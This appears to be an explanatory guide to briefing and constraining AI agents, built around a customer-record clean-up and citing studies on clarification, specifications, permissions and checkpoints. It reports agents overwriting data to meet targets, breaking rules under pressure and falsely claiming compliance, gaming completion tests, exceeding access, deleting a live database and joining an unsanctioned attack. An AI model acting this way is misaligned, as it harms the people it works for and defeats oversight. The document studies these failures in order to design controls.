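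Agents used more tokens (the units of text that models process) when the context was ambiguous, averaging 181,000 per run compared with about 107,000 with full information, perhaps because they searched for and compared possible sources.

The low scores for unclear goals include runs in which the agent stopped to ask a question, since nobody replied. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by replacing those runs' results with the ones the same model and harness got with full information. Success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints would have risen only to 3.2%, because agents rarely asked about them. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every question gets a complete answer. It also supports stating the limits first in a request, then the desired result, then the inputs.

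### Guessing, asking and drafting a plan

When a request is underspecified, an agent can guess what the person meant, ask them, or draft a plan that states its interpretation and lets them correct it.

Guessing is often the right choice, because nobody wants to be asked whether "Ltd" and "Limited" mean the same thing. But a guess about branches looks like a fact in the finished work, so the manager has no reason to check it.

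Models strongly tend to guess instead of asking the user. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes several earlier tests. In one, all ten language models asked too little, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to make up values that a tool required but the user had not supplied. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the weakness to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions, not to judge when they need to ask one. Trinh and colleagues also blame the usual benchmarks, which give a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent confirmed with the user.

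A draft plan has an advantage over a question because it doesn't rely on the agent to recognize its own doubt. The agent may not ask about branches, and the manager may not think to mention them, but she will probably notice a line such as "treat records with the same telephone number as one customer". The drawback, as with level-four agents, is that people may approve a proposed answer too quickly. Listing the doubtful choices separately from the routine steps should make that less likely.

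### What experiments show about asking

In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of whether AI agents do better when they can ask the user questions. They took 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and had a language model write a vaguer version of each. Agents then tried to fix the problem in one of three settings: with the full report, with the vague version and no chance to ask questions, or with the vague version and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

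Models solved up to 74% more problems when they asked questions than when they worked from the vague version alone. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89% of the result it got with full information. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, reached only 54%, partly because its questions were too general to bring out useful details.

But the instructions in that experiment forced the agents to ask. In a second experiment, agents received either a full or a vague report and were told that they could ask questions if they needed to. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly whether to ask 74% of the time, and 89% when the instructions said that asking was critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the researchers encouraged it. The simulated user was also more patient than most managers and had the locations of the files that needed changing.

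These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built 300 tasks in software and database work. Each task contains three to five gaps, most of which appear only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but the person answers only if a question targets one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three tries.

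| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent decides when to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent decides when to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The drop is real, but the study's design magnifies it. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a four-gap task only about 14% of the time. Given three tries, it would find all four at least once about 36% of the time. So a model can notice most gaps and still fail most tasks. Everyday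 requests often have fewer gaps, and an agent can fill some of them correctly by guessing.

Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training a model to ask good questions works better. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a small model to write questions for a coding agent, rewarding questions about information that matters to the task and that a user could plausibly supply. With this model's questions, the agent solved 36.8% of a set of vague problem reports, as many as with questions from the much larger GPT-5, and the user faced 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

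Users could usually answer questions about things they had observed, such as an error message, but not about the internal state of the software. Likewise, the manager can say which of two invoices a customer received, but probably not which database field the agent should use to match records.

How often an agent asks for clarification depends on its harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. On Huang and colleagues' underspecified tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

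The timing of an answer can matter too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers (2026) withheld a piece of information from agents, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run. They again counted a task as passed if one of three tries succeeded. On short tasks with tools, agents that never learned the missing goal passed 40% of the time. The rate was 78% if they learned it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three-tenths, and 44% at halfway. When the agents lacked an input instead, such as which data source to use, the pass rate fell more gradually, from 46% with an early answer to 36% with one at halfway, compared with 33% with no answer.

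Gulati and colleagues conclude that goals need to be settled almost immediately and that inputs can wait until about halfway. The evidence is much stronger for goals than for inputs, where the gain was only three percentage points on 28 cases. Late answers also did better in other settings. On software repairs, supplying the goal nine-tenths of the way through still raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%, which is hard to reconcile with their summary's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

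On their own, models asked questions late or not at all. In 100 office-work sessions for each model, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, starting around the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent can't just ask all its questions at the start, though. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database request but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. In the customer-record job, the agent should confirm the purpose before it does anything, then look through the records. When it finds pairs of records that share a telephone number but have different invoice addresses, it should ask about branches before merging anything.

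### When a question is worth its cost

Every question interrupts someone, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask. Horvitz (1999) derived one from decision theory in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* while building LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted this help. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar without asking.

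Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if not. The expected utility of an option weights these two values by their probabilities:

EU(option) = *p* × value if wanted + (1 − *p*) × value if unwanted.

Each option is a straight line when graphed against *p*. Acting does best when the user certainly wants help and worst when the user certainly doesn't, while doing nothing is the reverse. Asking usually falls between them, since it is less annoying than opening an unwanted calendar but slower than opening a wanted one right away. The lines therefore cross at two thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the higher one.

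The manager's case is simpler because she has already requested the job, so doing nothing is not an option. What remains uncertain is whether the agent has understood her. Let *m* be the chance that it has misread the request, *R* the cost of rework if it has, *Q* the cost of a question, and *V* the value of a correct result. If the agent acts on its reading, the expected value is *V* − *mR*. If it asks first and the answer settles the matter, the value is *V* − *Q*. Asking is better when

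*mR* > *Q*, or equivalently *m* > *Q*/*R*.

The agent should ask when the chance of misreading, multiplied by the time rework would take, exceeds the time the question would take. Suppose the manager needs 3 minutes to read and answer a question about branches, and sorting out the wrong merges would take 40 minutes. The threshold is then a 3/40, or 7.5%, chance of misreading. An agent that is 90% sure of its reading should ask, and one that is 95% sure should carry on.

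The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. It falls to 0.25% if the agent deletes the old records and someone would need 20 hours to rebuild them from a backup. It rises to about 33% if the manager is concentrating on something else and needs 10 minutes to get back to her work, because the question then takes up 13 minutes of her time. Horvitz made the same point about attention, and LookOut let users set the thresholds.

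Delay also raises the threshold. If the agent and a colleague are doing the 40 minutes of work step by step and are halfway through, a question can save only the remaining 20 minutes, so it is worth asking only if the chance of misreading is above 15%. This is one reason early questions are usually worth more, as they were in most of Gulati and colleagues' tests.

The rule assumes that the answer settles the matter, but often it won't. The manager may not know which branches pay separately, or the agent may misread her answer too. If an answer removes a misreading only with probability *s*, the threshold becomes *Q*/(*sR*). If answers work half the time, the threshold doubles to 15%. Sending the question to the accounts colleague, who knows the branches, would lower it again.

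The rule also assumes that someone will notice the mistake and redo the work. If nobody does, the calculation should instead use the harm the mistake causes, such as a customer receiving another branch's prices. Finally, the agent has to estimate *m*, and the experiments on asking give little reason to trust its estimate. A firm can partly avoid this problem by listing in advance a few matters on which the agent must always ask.

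Horvitz suggested another way to handle doubt, which is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day. Similarly, an agent can merge the records that share a tax number and invoice address, and hand back the rest as a list.

### Planning together and approving a written specification

An agent that judges each doubt separately can ask too little. Suppose it makes ten assumptions about the clean-up, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. None reaches the 7.5% threshold for asking. But if the assumptions are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even if a single 40-minute correction fixed everything, the expected rework would be 16 minutes. It would therefore be worth the manager's time to spend five minutes reading a plan that lists all ten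 assumptions.

Experienced users of coding agents already work this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and identified four kinds of oversight work: planning with the agent, setting controls in advance, watching the agent during the task, and reviewing the result. They argue that earlier research concentrated on the last two and overlooked what people do to prevent problems. All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews are good evidence of what committed users do, but they can't show whether planning improves the results.

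In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose turning these conversations into permanent documents, though they have not tested the idea. People would write a structured brief, and the agent would send back a formal request for consultation when it met a trade-off it couldn't resolve. Both sides would keep every version, so the accounts colleague could later read what the manager and the agent had agreed, including the purpose of the mailing.

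In **specification-driven work**, a person approves a full written specification before the agent produces anything else. Thareja, Safri and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity and Scale in AI-Assisted Workflow Management*, tried this on a large computing job in medical imaging. The job trained one model in repeated rounds on scans divided among several simulated institutions, and it took 2,679 steps on machines at four sites.

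The agent first drafted a specification from a description of the aims. While doing so, it offered the user two ways to organise the rounds. One was faster to schedule and the other made failures easier to contain, and the user chose the second. The finished document ran to about 7,000 words and separated three kinds of statement:

- Constraints are properties the result must have. In the customer-record job, every order must stay attached to a customer.
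- Non-constraints are choices the person deliberately leaves to the agent, such as the order in which it compares records. Writing them down tells the reviewer what to ignore.
- Expected outcomes are the things the agent must produce and the tests they must pass, such as a mailing list with no repeated addresses.

The specification helped most later, when Thareja and colleagues checked the program against it in addition to having the agent repair crashes. The check found three errors that had not caused a crash. Because of one of them, the job had trained for 1,700 steps on random numbers instead of medical images. An agent that looked only for failures would have missed this. Without a written statement of what the data should be, there would have been much less to check the program against.

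The main objection is the effort required. Reading 7,000 words takes about half an hour, and judging them takes longer. By the rule for asking, spending half an hour on review to avoid 40 minutes of rework is worthwhile only if a serious misreading is at least 75% likely. The review is easy to justify for the medical-imaging job because building a comparable system by hand had taken an estimated three to four months. The agent also relied on a library of instructions that took about 15 developer-days to prepare, although later projects can reuse it.

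The evidence on either side is thin. Thareja and colleagues studied one project, using a tool they had built themselves and no control group. Huang and colleagues' figures show that agents do much better with complete information, but the figures don't include the time a person would spend supplying it. When Thareja and colleagues had independent AI reviewers check the program, the reviewers worked from just eleven constraints, so a page of statements that someone can check may provide much of the benefit of the full document. A page is probably enough for the customer records.

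### How specifications go wrong

A specification can contain too much. In *Asking What Matters*, success often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because the answers gave them irrelevant or unusable material to read. Details the agent could find by itself may not help either. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% of the problems for which it had obtained file locations from the user and 55% of the others. The difference is small and the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty, but the researchers saw the model search for a file after being given its location.

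Specifying the method can also produce the wrong result. If the manager wants one record per paying customer but tells the agent to match records by telephone number, the procedure will fail on branches. It is usually better to describe the result and leave the method open, unless the method matters for legal or safety reasons.

The opposite failure is harder to see. People leave out **tacit requirements**, the things they know so well that they don't think to mention them. Everyone in the sales office may know that the two J. Hartleys at one address are father and son with separate accounts. The manager won't write this down, and she won't notice the gap however often she rereads her request. The agent won't notice it either if both men share a surname, an initial and a telephone number.

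Examples help, because choosing a pair that should stay separate makes the manager think about why. She can also have the accounts colleague read the request before the agent does, or ask to see the first 20 proposed merges before the agent prepares the rest. A wrong merge will often remind someone of a rule that nobody could have stated in advance, and that rule should then go into the specification.

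The last failure concerns the test of completion. An agent works toward passing this test, and it may be able to pass without doing the task. Suppose the manager had written "You are done when we have fewer than 11,500 records." The agent could pass by merging any 501 pairs, whether or not they were duplicates. It could also do this without trying to cheat, if its matching rule were far too loose.

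Software developers often face this problem because they commonly define "done" as passing a set of automated tests. Some of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Hassan and colleagues collect evidence that this is unsafe. In one study they cite, more rigorous testing showed that 29.6% of plausible-looking fixes were wrong or broke something else. In another, a manual audit lowered GPT-4's measured solve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. Those figures come from older models and will have changed, but a better model doesn't fix a weak test, and its more convincing work may make the weakness harder to notice.

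One defence is to check the steps as well as the output. In Huang and colleagues' directory-permissions task, the agent had to produce a file reporting the permissions, but the task counted as complete only if the agent had also made the required changes and run the validation step.

Another is to combine tests so that no single shortcut satisfies them all. The manager's test has two halves for this reason. An agent that merges too little leaves matching pairs behind, and one that deletes records to remove the pairs loses orders. But an agent that merges the Leeds and York branches would still pass, because all the orders survive and no matching pair remains. To catch this, she could set aside 30 pairs that she and the accounts colleague have already judged, including ten that must stay separate, and hide the answers from the agent until it says it has finished.

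## Setting limits on what the system may do and produce

The manager's request contains limits, such as leaving out disputed invoices and not contacting customers. The agent will keep to them if it reads them correctly, still has them in its context when they matter, and puts them ahead of finishing the job. The administrator can make some of these limits harder to break, as with the block on outgoing email.

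### Stated and enforced limits

Limits can apply to five things:

- actions, such as merging a record, deleting one or sending an email
- data, meaning what the agent may read, change or pass on
- spending, both on running the model and on anything the agent can buy
- time, from the length of a single command to the date when the agent loses access
- the form and content of the output, such as the columns in a list or the claims in a letter.

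Going through all five helps find gaps. A firm that thinks only about actions may forbid the agent from deleting records but forget that it can read every customer's bank details.

A **stated limit** is an instruction that the model may misread, forget or disregard. An **enforced limit** is applied by software outside the model. For example, an agent told "do not delete anything" can still delete a record, but if an administrator gives it a login without permission to delete, the database will reject a delete command regardless of the agent's reasoning.

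Software can enforce a limit only if it can detect a breach. It can easily detect a deletion, but it can't tell whether two J. Hartleys at one address are father and son. Limits that need this kind of judgement have to be given as written instructions, and a person has to check the result. Stating the enforced limits also helps, because an agent that meets an unexplained refusal may treat it as a fault and look for another way to finish.

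### Standing instruction files

People who use an agent regularly often put their usual instructions in a file so that they don't have to repeat them. Coding agents look for a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and load it into the model's context at the start of each session. The file might list which tests to run, which tools to use and which folders to leave alone. The sales office could keep a similar page on how the firm treats branches and who may write to customers.

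Instruction files such as AGENTS.md change how coding agents behave but don't necessarily improve their results. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on 438 programming tasks with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and AI-generated files lowered it slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. The files also added about 20% to the cost. The agents generally followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. This is weak evidence that agents would follow limits that get in the way of a task, because a recommended tool helps with the task.

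For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files from 268 real projects and had a language model write small programs to test whether agents' code changes complied with individual instructions. They could test 2,053 instructions. Agents followed 54.4% of these in every relevant change, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some but not all. Someone who finds that an agent follows a few instructions therefore learns little about whether it follows the rest.

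There was little evidence about any single instruction. The median instruction had only three relevant changes, though the split persisted among instructions with five or more. Voria and colleagues also checked 94 of the testing programs by hand and found that only 71% tested the right thing. The faulty programs often treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which overstates the share of ignored instructions. Others tended to count irrelevant changes as compliance, which understates it. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

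Many instructions can't be checked this way. A developer may tell the agent to run a linter, a program that looks for common mistakes, but nothing in the finished files shows whether it did. If the firm wants to know later whether the agent kept to a limit, the limit should be on something that leaves a record.

The best evidence on office work comes from *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at the data company Surge AI wrote 65 tasks in areas such as insurance and medical billing, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 model set-ups met every requirement in 36.2% of its attempts. This figure does not measure how often agents respected prohibitions, because 72% of the requirements were things the agent had to do, and forgiving one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading set-ups' scores. Some failures did involve limits, such as when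 agents carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or granted a plausible request from someone with no authority to make it.

### Stated limits under pressure

A stated limit is tested hardest when the agent can't finish its task without breaking the limit. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such situations. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result just above the cut-off. One model decided without evidence that those 25 results were data-entry errors and overwrote them.

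Li and colleagues tested 12 models, including several from 2026. The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25% or above. Grok 4.20 broke constraints in 56.4% of runs even when the prompt mentioned a target without demanding that the model reach it. Compared with their predecessors, newer models had higher violation rates in four product families and lower rates in five. A panel of AI models judged the runs, and no model judged its own. Because the test covered only 40 situations, the true rate for Claude Opus 4.7 could still be almost 9%.

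Where people write a limit also matters. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models (models that anyone can download and run) office tasks that could not be completed without breaking a rule. The right response was to do part of the job, stop and report. In some runs the user stated the rule in the request, and in others it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers also ran each task with and without pressure to finish, meaning instructions to keep working until the job was done and up to six automatic reminders. The table shows how often the models broke the rule.

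| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke a document's rule, the rule had already appeared on their screen 98.3% of the time. In 87 of the 98 cases that the researchers examined more closely, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before it acted.

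These rates come from a forced conflict with nobody available to answer a question, so everyday rates should be lower. They also varied widely between models. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke a document's rule in 1.0% of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used only one harness. Still, the gap between the rows appeared for every model, so the manager has good reason to copy the important limits into her request even if the office handbook already contains them.

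She should also be careful with phrases such as "don't stop until it's fully done". Half of the additional violations under pressure happened when the agent had only its opening instructions, before any reminders. She can easily add that she will accept an incomplete job with an honest list of what remains, although these experiments didn't measure how much that would help.

The person overseeing an agent also can't rely on it to tell her when it has broken a limit. Lee and colleagues examined the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent broke a rule only under pressure. In 60 of those reports, the agent falsely claimed that it had complied.

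### How limits disappear in long sessions

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the harness has the model write a summary, discards the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. Engineers call this **compaction**. The model loses any information that is neither in the summary nor saved elsewhere.

Summaries are especially likely to leave out limits. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed agents rebuilding a piece of software under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

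Salle and colleagues then examined 269 user instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model summarizes what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a prohibition. An agent can also work out from its own files what it has been building, but not which folder it was supposed to avoid.

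The study doesn't show that losing the rules led to bad behaviour. The agents that cheated on the software task had started before the first summary. But if a limit is no longer in an agent's context, the agent can keep to it only by luck.

Agents may also follow instructions less reliably even when nothing has been summarized. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that agents tended to comply less with an instruction as they wrote more code in a session, while the length of the instruction file, between 25 and 500 lines, made no detectable difference. The instruction was deliberately trivial, so the results may differ for harder ones. The study recommends having the harness repeat important rules during the session and using automatic checks afterward.

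In the customer-record job, a summary may drop a limit such as "leave out anyone with a disputed invoice". The administrator can avoid the problem by removing those customers from the data before the agent starts.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Before running an action the agent proposes, the harness checks it against a list of permission rules and allows it, refuses it or holds it for approval. The safest setup gives deny rules precedence over allow rules and requires approval for any action the list doesn't mention.

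The difficult part is deciding how broad a rule should be. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes programmers who let Claude Code, the company's coding agent, run any Python program without asking. This is practically the same as allowing every command, because a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. Similarly, if the administrator lets the agent send any command to the database because it needs to merge records, the agent can also delete them. A tool that can only merge two records is much safer.

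*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes firms that use Claude Code and have chosen limits much like the manager's. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, deny commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the agent's automatic approval to exclude messages to other people. Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, passes agents' requests to outside tools through a separate layer that narrows their permissions. These customer stories come from the company that sells Claude Code, so they show what some firms do but not how well it works.

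Fixed rules can't anticipate every harmful action, so some products add a second model that judges each action before it runs. In Claude Code, this classifier acts after the fixed rules, and it blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also describes actions the classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The read-only limit failed because Claude had the power to grant far more access. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public site instead.

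Anthropic chose examples in which its classifier worked. A classifier is separate from the model doing the work, but it still relies on judgement and will sometimes be wrong. For a limit that must always hold, it is better to give the system a login that lacks the relevant permission.

### Isolated environments and budgets

An **isolated environment** limits what the agent can reach, so nobody has to list every forbidden action. In tests by Lee and colleagues, each agent worked on a simulated office computer without internet access. It had copies of the company's documents and tools that accepted only the identity issued for that task. An agent isolated this way at the sales office could damage the copied records, but it couldn't change a real invoice or email a customer.

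The lack of such a separation explains a well-known failure. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no further changes without his permission. His instruction was the only limit, and the agent still had access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically.

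Isolation can also be less complete than people think. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The boundary around each agent was meant to be the limit, but the agents could reach one another and an outside company. Lee and colleagues connect the incident with pressure to finish, since OpenAI had trained these agents to be persistent and some of their tasks were impossible. The administrator should therefore test the boundary from the agent's own login before the clean-up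 starts, for instance by trying to open the live database and send an email.

A budget limits the damage from failures that nobody predicted. Li and colleagues gave each agent 50 steps and stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds. Without a budget, a persistent agent can use a lot of computation. When Lee and colleagues put agents under pressure to finish, the median amount of text the model read per run rose from 255,000 to 934,000 tokens.

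Software outside the model has to track the budget, because an agent may miscount or fail to apply it. The firm also has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the agent stops halfway through a merge, a customer's orders could be split between two records, so the merge tool should either complete each merge or undo it.

### Automatic checks on the output

A program can check the system's output before anyone uses it. The simplest checks cover its format, such as whether every proposed merge names two records and gives a reason. Other checks can cover some of the content, for instance by rejecting a mailing list that repeats an address.

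People checking an agent's work can easily forget to look for changes it should not have made. Counting items catches side effects that nobody thought to forbid individually. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add three interviews to a calendar of 283 events. The agent passed the check only if the calendar ended with exactly 286 events and the agent had not added or removed any email.

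In the customer-record job, suppose 40 customers have disputed invoices and the administrator removes them, so that the copy holds 11,960 records. After the agent has finished, a program can check that:

- the copy still holds 11,960 records, active and inactive together
- the number of inactive records equals the number of merges in the log
- every order is still there exactly once
- no tax number or invoice address differs from the original.

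The last check is necessary because the agent in the clinical-trial task could edit the data that determined whether it had succeeded. The manager's test of completion requires that no two active records share both a tax number and an invoice address, so an agent could pass it by changing a tax number. The checking program should therefore use a separate original that the agent can't alter.

Someone also has to check the checks. The faulty testing programs in Voria and colleagues' study had all passed two rounds of automatic screening.

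### A limit policy for the customer records

The manager and the administrator can now write down all the limits. The request to the agent should include every one, even those that software enforces.

| Limit | Applies to | How the firm applies it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work only on Monday's copy of the database | Data | Enforced: the agent's login opens nothing else | A mistake in the live records could affect invoices before anyone noticed |
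| Leave out customers with disputed invoices | Data | Enforced: the administrator removes them from the copy | Summaries often drop exclusions, and the agent can't alter records it doesn't have |
| Never delete a record; mark the merged one inactive | Actions | Enforced: the login has no right to delete | The firm must be able to reverse a wrong merge |
| Do not contact customers | Actions | Enforced: no email tool and no internet access | Nobody can take back a message that a customer has read |
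| Make no more than 900 merges | Actions | Enforced: the merge tool counts, then refuses | An agent with a faulty matching rule may not notice that it has gone too far |
| Do not merge records with different invoice addresses; list them for accounts | Actions | Enforced: the merge tool compares the addresses | A simple comparison can catch the branches |
| Spend no more than £50 or eight hours | Spending and time | Enforced: the harness stops the job | An agent that is stuck may not stop by itself |
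| Keep relatives at one address separate | Content | Stated: the accounts colleague checks | Only someone who knows the customers can judge |
| Give a true reason for every merge | Form and content | Partly enforced: a program checks that a reason is there, and a person judges whether it is true | A program can't tell a good reason from a plausible one |
| If a limit prevents you from finishing, stop and list what is left | Output | Stated | The agent needs an acceptable way to leave the job incomplete |

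The first four lines need enforcement most, because a breach could reach a customer, damage the firm's position in a dispute or destroy information. The cap and the budget also need it, because they are meant for cases where the agent's own judgement has already failed.

The cap of 900 comes from a sample. Suppose the manager checks 200 random records by hand and finds that 20 have a duplicate in the database. That suggests about 1,200 such records, or 600 merges if they come in pairs. With a sample that small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 850 merges. A cap of 900 therefore shouldn't interrupt a sound job, but it will stop an agent that has started to merge everyone with the same surname. Because the cap only limits the number of merges, it won't catch 600 wrong ones.

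Working on a copy adds some steps. Customers will keep placing orders in the live database, so the firm can't replace it with the cleaned copy a week later. Once the accounts colleague has approved the list of merges, the administrator should apply it to the live records, skipping any pair that has changed since Monday. The administrator should also delete the copy when the job is over, because it contains customers' personal details.

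### When limits conflict

Suppose the manager gets impatient and tells the agent to write to customers whose addresses look doubtful, but the administrator has ruled out any contact. The administrator's limit should prevail, because the administrator is responsible for outgoing email and so has more authority over the matter.

Software can settle such conflicts by rank. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the default permission mode for a whole organisation and add rules that block an action even when a user requests it. Users may still be able to leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves, so these rules restrain the agent more than the person. In general, people with less authority should be able to tighten a limit but not loosen it. For example, the manager could lower the cap to 300 merges, but only the administrator could raise it to 2,000.

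Models are less reliable at ranking written instructions. Lee and colleagues closely examined some violations under pressure. In 83% of these, agents cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule, even though the user had no authority to lift it. An agent that always follows the original document will also make mistakes. In some of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, the handbook's author had amended a procedure by email, and the agent was supposed to follow the amendment. The request should therefore specify who can change which rule, for instance that only accounts may decide how to treat branches.

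Another problem for a firm with many agents is that each may contain its own version of the rules. Cheng and Cheng propose moving approval thresholds and escalation rules out of individual applications and into a shared component that every agent must consult. The firm could then change a threshold once for all agents, though a mistake in the shared component would also affect them all.

### How limits erode through use

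Even when a limit is enforced, people who can remove it may do so when they tire of it. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users who ran its coding agent, Claude Code, from the command line in June 2026 had manually created a rule letting the agent run some shell commands (text commands to the computer) without asking. Some 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules broad enough to have much the same effect. The share of users with these manually created rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

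Anthropic reports that 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The company published these figures to support replacing approval prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in showing that prompts fail. The figures also don't show how many users were working in isolated environments, where broad permissions do less harm.

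A programmer who has approved the same harmless command thirty times writes a rule to allow it, and makes it a little broader than necessary to avoid writing another one tomorrow. The rule then erodes the limit by allowing every later command that fits it, including ones the programmer never had in mind. Claude Code's automatic mode partly addresses this by ignoring the broadest allow rules while it is on, but those rules stay in the settings file and take effect again when the user switches modes.

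The sales office can expect the same thing. If the merge tool blocks every pair with different invoice addresses, and the accounts colleague finds that dozens of them differ only because one says "Street" and the other "St", he will soon ask the administrator to turn the comparison off. The administrator should instead set the tool to treat "St" and "Street" as the same, and have that change expire when the clean-up ends.

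## Choosing when the system must stop and ask

The limit policy allows some actions, blocks others, and requires a person's agreement for the rest. A **checkpoint** is a point at which the system must stop for a person's answer or approval. If there are too many checkpoints, the accounts colleague spends his week approving merges he could have made himself. If there are too few, he may learn on the last day that the agent has been using a bad matching rule since the first hour.

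### Four ways to place checkpoints

| Where the agent stops | In the customer-record job | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | The accounts colleague approves each of 600 merges | Short jobs, or an agent nobody has tried before | It takes hours, and people stop reading |
| At fixed intervals | He reviews the work after every 40 merges | Errors that spread to later steps | Harm can happen between two checks |
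| Before listed kinds of action | He approves the list before anyone changes the live database | Actions that nobody can undo | Someone has to think of the action in advance |
| When the system reports doubt | The agent asks about two J. Hartleys at one address | Cases that nobody listed | The agent has to notice its own doubt |

It is hard to list which kinds of action need approval, because the same kind of action can have different effects. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. The developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before it uploads a file, but scrolls down a page without asking. Clicking a button might open a menu or pay for a flight, so a second model judges whether each click needs the user's approval.

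Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour. Several wanted to approve payments, emails or subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan when they had requested the change themselves. These preferences don't show whether the approvals stopped any errors.

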